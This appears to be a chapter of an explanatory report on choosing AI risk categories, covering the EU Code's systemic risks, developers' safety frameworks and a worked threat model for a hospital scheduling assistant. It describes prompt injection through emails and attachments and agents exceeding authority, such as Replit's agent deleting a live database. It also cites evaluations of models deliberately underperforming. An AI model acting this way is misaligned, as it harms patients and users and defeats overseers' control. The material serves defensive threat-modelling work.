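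Listing poor testing as a separate risk is useful because a weak test can make every other result look better than it is. Suppose the payment assistant makes no errors on 500 supplier invoices, and the business then uses it to pay wages. The perfect score is little evidence of how well it handles wages (unrepresentative testing), and nobody had ruled out that use (incomplete usage definition). IBM tags the second problem as specific to generative AI, which makes sense because a language model can be given almost any task, unlike a credit-scoring model built for one.

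A missing log harms nobody by itself, but it makes other failures harder to notice and repair. Evaluators should therefore report governance findings separately from the count of harms.

These findings have no attack success rate because they don't involve attacks, but an evaluator can still measure some of them. If she draws 50 past payments at random and finds the invoice and approval for 46, then 92% of the sample is traceable. Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the other four payments, since one untraceable transfer of $40,000 matters more than four untraceable refunds of $30. Other findings are yes or no, such as whether a named person has the authority to switch the assistant off.

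Documents alone are weak evidence, because a company can write a policy and ignore it. For example, a policy might require a bookkeeper to review every payment over $500, while the log shows that each approval came two seconds after the request. The bookkeeper might then say in an interview that they get 300 requests a day and approve them all.

### The EU's list of systemic risks

Fitting a taxonomy to a product usually means dropping the categories that don't apply, but some have to stay, however unlikely the harm seems, because a rule requires them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act, lists such categories. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text of the Code's section on severe risks.

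That chapter covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced ones. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter is meant for the developers of these models, who have to test whether the models can help with bioweapons. A business that merely licenses a model for a companion or a payment assistant has no such duty under the chapter.

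Under the Code, developers must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making a weapon much easier for a malicious person to build.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
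- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Developers must also look for other risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples, including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to public mental health and concentration of power. Developers then work out which of these risks are systemic for their model. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on the model.

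Deciding which risks qualify takes a lot of judgement. Emotional dependence on chatbots could count as a risk to public mental health, which a model with hundreds of millions of users could affect at scale. But weaker models can foster dependence too, so a developer might argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models and leave it out. Developers can't use that argument to leave out any of the four specified risks.

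The rule on thresholds is also stricter for the four specified risks. For each, the developer must define measurable levels based at least partly on the model's capabilities, including one the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, the developer may use different criteria if levels don't suit them.

The Code's drafters drew on a passage of the AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*. The passage also mentions harmful bias and discrimination, but the drafters did not make these a fifth specified risk. Elsewhere, the Code includes discriminatory bias as a tendency that could give rise to systemic risk.

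### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The Code divides the possible sources of systemic risk into 14 capabilities (what a model can do), 10 propensities (what it tends to do), and 13 affordances and other factors (what its configuration and surroundings make possible). The same division works for an ordinary product.

| Source of risk | Examples from the Code | Question about the payment assistant |
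|---|---|---|
| Capability | Using tools; evading human oversight | Could it split a large payment to stay under the $500 approval limit? |
| Propensity | Lawlessness; hallucination | Does it do so when a bill is overdue? |
| Affordance | Access to tools; level of human oversight | Can it send several payments in a row without a person seeing them? |

Each question needs a different kind of test. To measure a capability, testers try to get the model's best performance, because anything less would underestimate it. To measure a propensity, they give the model ordinary tasks and count how often it misbehaves. They can often settle a question about affordances by reading the configuration. Separating the questions also helps in choosing remedies. For example, a daily spending cap would limit the damage from split payments even if the assistant remained able and inclined to make them.

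Affordances depend most on the product, and model developers often know the least about them. A developer may not know, for example, that a small company has connected its model to a bank account. The chapter applies to models, not systems, but developers are still supposed to consider the software that others might foreseeably build around a model. They must document how the model fits into AI systems "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of it, and keep the documentation for at least 10 years.

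### Enforcement in late 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. The office asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about the obligations that apply only to them. Companies that haven't signed the Code are expected to comply in some other way.

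The office may struggle to check the answers thoroughly. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the chairs who led the drafting of the chapter had recommended a safety unit of 100.

The makers of the companion and the payment assistant have legal duties of their own. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes several that apply to AI systems:

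- Since August 2, chatbots have had to tell users that they are interacting with an AI.
- A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content about people without their consent, took effect on December 2.
- Rules for "high-risk" systems will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws regulate.

If the companion can generate pictures, its makers need to test for the banned content even if they expect users to ask for it rarely. Enforcement of the high-risk rules will depend heavily on national authorities, and by March only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact.

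The AI Office has also opened a complaints channel for companies that build on other companies' models. The payment assistant's makers could use it if the model developer's documentation doesn't meet the Act's requirements.

### The developers' own lists

Leading AI developers also choose their own risk domains and publish them in safety frameworks, which outside groups then grade. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Fortune (2025) described the last as the possibility that models will improve themselves and escape human control.

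Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was working on a new version of the framework. On September 1, OpenAI placed a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, if suitably equipped, can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.

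Google DeepMind's framework covers CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation and misalignment, according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026). The framework's main thresholds are "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels in some domains (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how a domain becomes a test plan. Its CBRN chapter starts with threat modelling, then assesses the model against both kinds of level.

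Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company reports on risks and has outsiders review those reports. Anthropic has separate thresholds for novel and non-novel chemical or biological weapons, and its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the lower, non-novel threshold. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI progress. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, the company said it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

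All three companies include biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind and the EU Code cover manipulation, which is not among OpenAI's three categories. A company that leaves manipulation out of its own framework must still include it in an assessment under the Code.

OpenAI (2026) introduced the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how the company's practices fit the Code and a Californian law. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's own approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so an evaluator who quotes a rating should say which document it comes from.

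The overlap between the companies' lists and the EU's is weak evidence that the lists are right, because they are not independent. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that developers' frameworks served as a foundation for regulation, including the AI Act.

Developers choose these domains before they know what anyone will build. The company whose model powers both the companion and the payment assistant could not have predicted either product, so it looks for capabilities that could do enormous damage in many settings and could justify delaying a release. This is a sensible way to assess a model, but it omits much of what a deployer needs to know. The payment assistant's makers could read the whole assessment without learning how often the model pays the wrong supplier.

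### How well public benchmarks cover the EU's list

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked whether well-known benchmarks test for what the Code covers. They had a language model label 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by which of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities each question tests. The final Code has one more of each. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's chance-corrected agreement with human experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

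On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions tested for hallucination and 31.2% for unreliable performance. Prandi and colleagues describe these as shares of the relevant questions, but their counts give these figures only when divided by all the questions in each benchmark. The shares for all categories add up to about 136% because a question can count in more than one.

None of the questions tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. None tested whether models collude with one another.

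Prandi and colleagues then decided which capabilities and propensities contribute to each of the four specified risks, because the Code doesn't include this.

| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most direct capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN |
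| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight |

The coverage of manipulation looks excellent only because hallucination and bias count towards it. More than 80% of the hallucination questions are also a poor fit, because they come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, and a wrong answer counts as a hallucination even if the model didn't know the right one. Most of the questions under loss of control test knowledge of ethical theories rather than whether a model will accept being switched off.

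The model seems to have mislabelled questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by experts. It marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. Prandi and colleagues instead take this as a sign of the exam's forward-looking design.

The larger limitation is the choice of benchmarks. MMLU supplies 59% of the questions, and BBQ, a test of social bias, supplies 30%. The other four benchmarks test reasoning, common sense, truthfulness and expert knowledge. Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that developers often report or that seemed relevant to the Code, and most were never meant as safety evaluations. They left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test that they had found both OpenAI and Anthropic using, and they acknowledge that companies also commission confidential tests.

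The zero for evading oversight is therefore good evidence that a company can't rely on these six benchmarks to satisfy the Code, but not that nobody tests for this behavior. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, for example, has a section on whether the model notices that it is being evaluated and deliberately underperforms, which the Code counts as a form of deception.

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) chose benchmarks to fit the Code's four risks. Their September 2026 index tests 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They linked each benchmark to specific harms using the MIT AI Risk Repository, then linked those harms to the four risks. Identifying specific harms first helps because the legal categories are broad and each benchmark measures something narrow.

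Each item appears in its published form, in rewritten versions, and in a simulated conversation with background documents and some pressure on the model. The published form doesn't count towards the score, because models may have memorised it. Users of the index can choose between the average score and a worst-case score that uses only the lowest result for each item. If a model scored 90 on each of four versions of an item and 40 on a fifth, its average would be 80 and its worst case 40.

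Switching to the worst case lowers the models' scores by 14 to 37 points. Part of the drop is arithmetic, since the lowest of several results can't be above their average. Even so, the worst case is more informative about an attacker who can keep rewording a request until one version works.

Users can also decide how much a model's general capability should count against it. If *s* is the safety score, *c* the capability score and *w* the weight on capability, the combined score is

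*s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 65, while a weaker model has scores of 60 and 30. With no weight on capability, the first model leads by 80 to 60. With a capability weight *w* of 0.5, the weaker model leads by about 65 to 53. Neither ranking is wrong, because the first compares only how the models behave, while the second also accounts for how much damage they might be able to do.

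The results also vary by risk. OpenAI's models score below xAI's on cyber offence (67.9 against 71.2) but well above them on manipulation (55.4 against 41.4), so a single overall grade would hide a difference that matters to some deployers.

In a human check, 83% of sampled rewrites and scenarios still tested the same harm as the original, and the rate was lowest for manipulation. Emmerson and colleagues caution that the index does not fully measure systemic risk or legal compliance. Of the 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

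## From a description of the system to a list of threats

Before a team can choose categories for a product, it has to describe the product and work out what could go wrong with it. It can do this in four steps: take an inventory, follow the data, profile the likely attackers, and look for dangerous combinations of access.

Take an assistant that handles appointments for a hospital's outpatient clinics. It reads patient records and incoming email, edits the clinics' calendar, and sends messages to patients. Receptionists also give it instructions in a chat window.

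### Taking an inventory

Microsoft's 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, recommends identifying what needs protection before considering attacks. This includes data, users' safety, their trust in the system and the integrity of its actions. Microsoft also advises deciding early what the system must never do. The hospital might decide that the assistant must never cancel a cancer treatment on its own or tell one patient about another.

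The team then describes the system as it really works, which may differ from the design documents.

| What to record | The hospital's assistant |
|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | Opens any patient's record, edits any clinic's calendar, and sends email and texts to anyone |
| Data it reads | Patient records, calendar entries, incoming email and attachments |
| Data it writes | Calendar entries and outgoing messages |
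| Users | Patients and receptionists |
| Bystanders | Relatives who share a patient's phone or inbox; other patients whose appointments move |
| Setting | Outpatient clinics, with receptionists on duty on weekdays |
| Human approval | Its instructions tell it to ask a receptionist before moving an urgent appointment, but the calendar accepts the change either way |

A design document might say only that receptionists approve urgent changes. Microsoft recommends also finding out how the system enforces that approval, and in this system nothing does. A similar lack of enforcement allowed Replit's coding agent to delete a live database.

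The inventory should also cover how the software assembles the text it gives the model. One prompt might contain the hospital's instructions, part of a patient's record and an email from a stranger. The model receives all of it as a single stream, so it may treat a sentence in the email as an instruction.

A generic list can help a team notice what it has left out. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* has four broad headings: the system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (such as tools and access), and the areas of life where harm could occur. Domain knowledge is easy to overlook for a scheduling tool, but the hospital's model has enough medical knowledge to answer questions about drugs, which nobody wanted it to do.

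### The operational design domain

An operational design domain states the conditions under which a system's designers intend it to work. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in snow.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits proposed using it for AI in general. Khlaaf argued that a general-purpose model has too many conceivable uses for anyone to assess them all. Aviation regulators have a more manageable task because they certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

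Khlaaf's version has five categories: the application, the people involved, the "vector" (the component or interface through which harm arises), protected characteristics such as race and disability, and assets. Assessors consider each category and how it interacts with the others. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the application is health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. This combination describes a skin cancer classifier that is more likely to miss cancer on darker skin because its training data underrepresented some groups.

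The hospital might define its assistant's domain as booking, moving and cancelling routine appointments for adults who write in English, while a receptionist is on duty. Each condition suggests a test just outside it:

- At 2 a.m., a patient asks to move Thursday's appointment and mentions chest pain.
- A mother writes about her son's appointment.
- A patient asks whether to stop taking a blood thinner before a scan.

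Patients will send such messages whether or not the domain includes them, so the hospital has to decide how the assistant should handle them. Khlaaf's category of protected characteristics also raises the question of whether an English-only service is acceptable for the hospital's patients.

### Following the data

A data flow diagram shows a system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties it deals with, and the data that moves between them. The team goes through the diagram and asks what could go wrong at each point where data passes from one to another.

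STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six kinds of threat, is useful for finding attacks but less useful for finding accidents. Khlaaf distinguishes security, which protects a system from its surroundings, from safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, and the hospital needs both.

| Crossing | Attack, with its STRIDE category | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email to assistant | An ex-partner writes as the patient (spoofing) | The assistant overlooks a symptom mentioned in a request |
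| Records to assistant | Hidden text in an email makes it open records the sender has no right to see (elevation of privilege) | It opens the record of another patient with the same name |
| Assistant to calendar | An attacker has it cancel other people's appointments (tampering) or fill every free slot (denial of service) | It moves an urgent appointment to make room for a routine one |
| Assistant to patients | An attacker has it send out private details (information disclosure) | It explains a change by mentioning another patient's treatment |

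The sixth category, repudiation, applies to the whole diagram. If the log doesn't link each cancellation to the email that prompted it, the sender can deny having requested it.

Prompt injection fits within STRIDE's six categories, but the categories may not lead anyone to think of it. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three threat-modelling methods designed for AI to a real business system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's ten risks for applications built on language models, nine of which were relevant.

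| Risk | STRIDE-based method | Two other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found by both |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Found | Found by both |
| Poisoned data or models | Found | Found by both |
| Unbounded consumption of computing resources | Found | Found by both |
| Supply chain; unsafe handling of outputs; excessive agency; leaks of the system's instructions; misinformation | Missed | Missed by both |

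This was a single system, and the researchers counted only clear matches. Even so, the gaps are worrying for the hospital. A team that relied on any of these methods could easily leave out "Moves an urgent appointment without approval", because it is a case of excessive agency.

### Hazard analysis for accidents

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, suits such cases. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) traces it to the view that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems start with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, whereas older methods look for a broken component. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds that a loss can occur even when every component in the control loop works properly.

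Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the hospital, one loss is dangerously late treatment, and the hazard is that an urgent patient has no suitable appointment. Next, they map who or what controls each part of the system. They then consider four ways each control action, such as moving an appointment, could be unsafe.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
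|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when it should | The assistant fails to bring forward an appointment that has become urgent |
| It happens when it shouldn't | It postpones chemotherapy to make room for a check-up |
| It happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It moves an appointment an hour beforehand, when the patient is already travelling |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | It moves an operation but not the blood test that must come first |

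Finally, analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen and write constraints to prevent it. For example, a constraint might require the calendar to reject any change to an urgent appointment that a receptionist hasn't approved.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that is much like the hospital's and can list calendar events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. Without any attacker involved, the agent moves the meeting and reveals the medical appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

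Their method starts by identifying everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it. The team lists what each person values and turns each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, while the other people at the meeting want to hear about changes promptly. These interests can conflict. An agent that never sends email would protect the user's privacy but leave colleagues unaware that the meeting had changed.

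Doshi and colleagues therefore wrote two rules precise enough for software to enforce. An email must not include data that is private from its recipient, and one email to each attendee must directly follow every calendar change. They checked a simplified model of the system with Alloy, a program that searches all possible sequences of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found leaks in the model without the rules but none after they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. But the guarantee depends on private data being labeled correctly, and they had not yet built the enforcement software for real agents.

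The analysis should also cover users' mistakes. Microsoft lists three common kinds of accidental misuse: overestimating a system's intelligence, using it for something its designers didn't intend, and accepting wrong outputs because the errors are hard to spot. A patient who asks the system about blood thinners may be making all three mistakes.

### Profiling attackers

The same weakness can attract very different attackers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five levels. Money, for example, ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months.

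Zhang argues that a test result is hard to interpret unless the testers say which attacker they had in mind. Zhang's examples include a lone extremist with graduate training in microbiology and a group of five criminals who have more money but know less about their targets. The extremist mainly needs help with planning, while the criminals need knowledge they lack. Describing both as "moderately capable" would hide that they require different tests.

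The levels can be hard to apply consistently. Zhang's microbiologist has little experience beyond consumer chatbots, but the profile lists the level meant for people who run their own models.

Zhang designed the taxonomy for weapons and cyberattacks involving models that anyone can download, so the hospital has to adapt it. The taxonomy covers what attackers can do but not their intent, and it treats access as part of infrastructure. Access deserves its own column here because sending an email costs an attacker almost nothing.

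| Attacker | Skill | Resources | Access | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-partner | Can write a convincing email | Little money, but months of time | Knows the patient's name and date of birth | Find out where she will be, or disrupt her care |
| Fraudster | Can hide instructions in an attachment | Enough money to send thousands of emails | Any outside email account | Steal records, or send scams from the hospital's address |
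| Receptionist | Knows the hospital's software | A few spare minutes | A legitimate login | Read a neighbour's record |

A red team of security experts might spend a week on hidden text and never try the ex-partner's polite, ordinary email. The profiles also affect how serious a threat is. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scores an attack that wastes a model's computing resources as more severe in a scenario where the attacker needs no special privileges.

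### Dangerous combinations

Some kinds of access are much more dangerous together than apart. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) names three: private data, untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The hospital's assistant has all three. Language models can't reliably tell whose instructions they should follow, so a stranger can email such an agent instructions to find private data and send it to the stranger. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

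Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* shows how the idea developed. He used the phrase on May 26, 2025, about a GitHub tool that let a malicious public post trick an agent into revealing private projects. He wrote the full explanation three weeks later. The Chromium browser project had adopted a similar rule in 2019, which lets its developers combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Willison wrote about that rule in August 2025, after someone pointed out the resemblance.

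Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) credits both sources. Under Meta's rule, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes things or communicates externally.

The third property is broader than Willison's. A hidden instruction could make the assistant cancel a hundred appointments without sending any data out, and the trifecta doesn't cover that attack.

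Each way for the hospital to comply has a drawback. It could replace email with a form that offers fixed choices, but then patients couldn't explain unusual needs. It could hide the records and the rest of the calendar from the assistant, which would then struggle to find free slots or tell which appointments are urgent. A receptionist could approve every message and calendar change, but that would take up much of the time the assistant saves.

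Approval also gives less protection than it appears to, and busy receptionists may be no more careful than the developers in an Anthropic study that Willison reports. In the study, 1,053 paid developers used a coding agent and, partway through, received a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused, whereas Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89% of the commands.

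Newer defences weaken the case for giving up useful tools. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the automatic check. Even if the attempts were independent, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, all involving coding agents. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and suggests that a malicious software package might still get through. The hospital should remove access it can easily do without, and test the assistant on the kinds of email it receives before relying on such a defence for the rest.

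Looking for combinations doesn't replace hazard analysis. The calendar agent that revealed a medical appointment needed only access to private data and the ability to send email, so it could have done this while complying with Meta's rule. Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes.

### Asking a language model for the list

A team can also give a language model a description of its system and ask for a list of threats. The evidence suggests this produces a useful but incomplete first draft.

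In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested a tool they had built on GPT-5. They ran it on applications that other developers had deliberately filled with security flaws, so the researchers knew which flaws there were to find. One was a mock bank with 63 flaws, 10 of them in its AI customer support.

| Method | Flaws covered, out of 63 |
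|---|---|
| Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, based on STRIDE | 35 |
| GPT-5 tool, given only the data flow diagram | 46 |
| GPT-5 tool, with some project documentation | 54 |
| GPT-5 tool, with more documentation | 52 |
| The last two lists merged | 58 |

Microsoft's tool missed all 10 AI flaws, while the best GPT-5 lists covered all of them. Providing more documentation didn't always improve the results, but merging two lists did. The score counts the flaws found and doesn't penalize irrelevant threats, so a tool could score well by listing almost everything.

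*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. It compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human novices and experts on two systems that use biometric authentication. The tools performed poorly, especially at finding the threats that experts had identified. One likely reason for the difference is that practice applications contain well-known kinds of flaws, while experts also notice what is unusual about a system.

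Language models may also find the right general area but miss the details. In *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026), a generated threat model at least touched on all 11 threats in a hidden reference list, but fully covered only five. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on sorting threats to 5G networks into STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but the improvement was not consistent or large enough to make them reliable.

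Models can also produce threats that don't apply to the system. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a tool that rejects any threat involving a component the system doesn't have, then asks an expert to flag false alarms. The drafting tool also needs protection. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to these tools and finds hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

Today's models are stronger than many in these studies and would probably draft better lists. But a model can't take into account that many of the clinic's patients share a phone with a relative unless someone puts that in the inventory. The comparisons also mostly concern security, so they offer little evidence about accidents such as the forgotten blood test. The hospital should ask the model to list possible accidents separately and have receptionists and clinicians correct the draft.

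### The hospital's threat list

The table lists the hospital's main threats before anyone has scored them. The last column shows what happens if the hospital removes the assistant's messaging tool and has receptionists phone patients instead.

| Threat | What helps to find it | Without the message tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions make the assistant send out patient records | Combinations of access | Gone, if the calendar can't send data out |
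| Hidden instructions make it cancel other patients' appointments | STRIDE | Remains |
| An ex-partner poses as a patient and learns when she will be at the hospital | Attacker profiles | Gone |
| An ex-partner poses as a patient and cancels her appointment | STRIDE | Remains |
| A fraudster makes it send scams from the hospital's address | Attacker profiles | Gone |
| A receptionist uses it to read a neighbour's record | Attacker profiles | Remains |
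| It reveals one patient's treatment while explaining a change to another | STPA | Gone |
| A patient follows its wrong advice about a medicine | Accidental misuse | Gone |
| It moves an urgent appointment without approval | STPA | Remains |
| It moves an operation but not the blood test that must come first | STPA | Remains |
| A patient mentions chest pain in a request and no person sees it | Operational design domain | Remains |
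| Nobody can establish who asked for a cancellation | STRIDE | Remains |
| A patient doesn't hear that an appointment has moved | STPA | Probably more likely |

Removing one tool eliminates five of the 13 threats. It probably makes another worse, because a busy receptionist may forget to call. It also moves some of the risk to the receptionist, who could reveal another patient's treatment over the phone or believe the ex-partner's story, although neither would then be a failure of the assistant.

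The change breaks Willison's trifecta only if the assistant has no other way to send data outside. Many calendars email an invitation when someone edits an appointment. If the hospital's does, an attacker could get the assistant to copy a patient's record into an appointment's notes and add the attacker's address as a guest. Even with invitations switched off, the assistant still has all three of Meta's properties, because it reads strangers' email, opens private records and changes the calendar.

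## Choosing categories and deciding how much to test each

The hospital has to turn the 13 threats on its list into a few categories and decide how many tests each category needs. It can't divide its tests evenly among the threats, because some overlap and some don't need this kind of test. For example, an evaluator would inspect the logs to find out whether anyone can trace a cancellation.

### GovTech Singapore's categories

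GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has published a practical method for choosing categories. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, give three steps for adapting general risks to one organisation:

1. Compile a list of relevant risks from existing sources, such as the MIT AI Risk Repository and applicable laws.
2. Consider how each risk would appear in practice and whether the organisation can accept it.
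3. Check the result with the legal, product, technical and compliance teams.

In one example, a maker of aerospace parts may not worry about hateful text but can't tolerate incorrect technical details, whereas the makers of a companion chatbot might accept an occasional false statement but not hateful text. The hospital should also consult receptionists and clinicians, who know what patients write.

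Goh and colleagues say that a finer category is worth having only if it leads to a different mitigation. Under this rule, the hospital can group questions about medicines with questions about symptoms, because the assistant should pass both to a nurse. Suicidal messages need their own category because someone must respond immediately. Changes to urgent appointments also need to be separate from other booking changes, because the calendar can require approval for them.

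The rule keeps a taxonomy manageable, but it could hide uneven performance. The assistant might give worse answers to patients who write poor English, even if the remedy is the same for everyone. The hospital can label each test with the kind of English it uses, without creating another category.

GovTech chose three categories for its own chatbots.

| Category | What it includes | Main concern |
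|---|---|---|
| Undesirable content | Hateful text, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct | Psychological harm, or damage to the agency's reputation |
| Specialised advice | Legal, financial and medical advice | People may trust a government chatbot and act on unqualified advice |
| Political content | Domestic politics, geopolitics, and policies on race and religion | The public service may appear biased |

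The hospital could drop political content and keep hateful text, but it would have to redefine medical advice. GovTech's definition covers any text about health, including access to healthcare, so confirming an appointment would count as a violation. A better definition for the hospital would cover only advice about symptoms, medicines or treatment that goes beyond the clinic's written instructions.

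The hospital also needs a different rule for suicidal messages. GovTech often uses refusal as a proxy for safety. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot, which should avoid responding to messages about self-harm, even with a safe and empathetic reply. At the hospital, "I can only help with appointments" would be a dangerous reply to a suicidal patient. A reply should pass only if it gives the patient a crisis contact and the system alerts a staff member.

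GovTech's taxonomy has no categories for leaked records, hidden instructions or unauthorised actions. That was reasonable for a pilot on chatbots, but the hospital's assistant can open records and change bookings. Singapore has since released a starter kit for testing agents, which covers the tools they use, the data they access and the decisions they make (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). The kit's four-step approach also starts with identifying risks and designing tests (Telecompaper, *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*).

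### Existential risk and the developer's tests

Goh and colleagues advise organisations to focus on "concrete, present-day harms" because existential risk offers them little practical guidance. This advice is sensible for the hospital because no test of an appointments assistant can measure the probability of human extinction, and the hospital could do little with such an estimate.

But a team could take the advice too far and drop every risk that sounds like loss of control. Some of the behaviours behind that concern can be tested on a small scale, such as an assistant getting around an approval rule. The Hugging Face intrusion, a year after GovTech's paper, showed that agents can already cause serious harm by exceeding their authority. The hospital can leave out extinction risk and still test whether its assistant stays within its limits.

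Model developers already test for the most severe risks. Goh and colleagues say their tests should "complement, not replace" developers' evaluations, and they worry that their framework could shift the burden away from developers. The hospital should read the developer's safety report before choosing a model.

However, the developer's results may not hold for the finished assistant. Goh and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless data, access to a collection of documents, and small changes to a system's instructions each made models less safe. The hospital should therefore run a modest number of tests for hateful text even if the developer has already tested for it.

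### The pilot and a first test plan

GovTech tried its framework on two public-facing chatbots. The team curated 1,600 basic prompts, then used attack templates to produce 33,600 harder ones, 21 for each basic one. The tests revealed problems that the developers could fix before launch. Goh and colleagues don't publish the scores, so the pilot is better evidence that an agency can carry out this process than of how many failures the process finds.

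They recommend starting with a small set of prompts and expanding it. They also allow more prompts for some risks than others, to reflect how common and severe the risks are, but give no formula for dividing the prompts.

A common approach is to rate each category's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings to get a score. Suppose the hospital can run 2,000 tests. It first gives each category 100, in case a low score is wrong, then divides the remaining 1,400 in proportion to the scores. The ratings below are invented.

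| Category | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another patient's data disclosed | 5 | 3 | 15 | 489 |
| Hidden instructions in email | 3 | 4 | 12 | 411 |
| Unqualified medical advice | 4 | 3 | 12 | 411 |
| Unrequested booking changes | 4 | 2 | 8 | 307 |
| Mishandled suicidal message | 1 | 5 | 5 | 230 |
| Hateful text | 2 | 1 | 2 | 152 |

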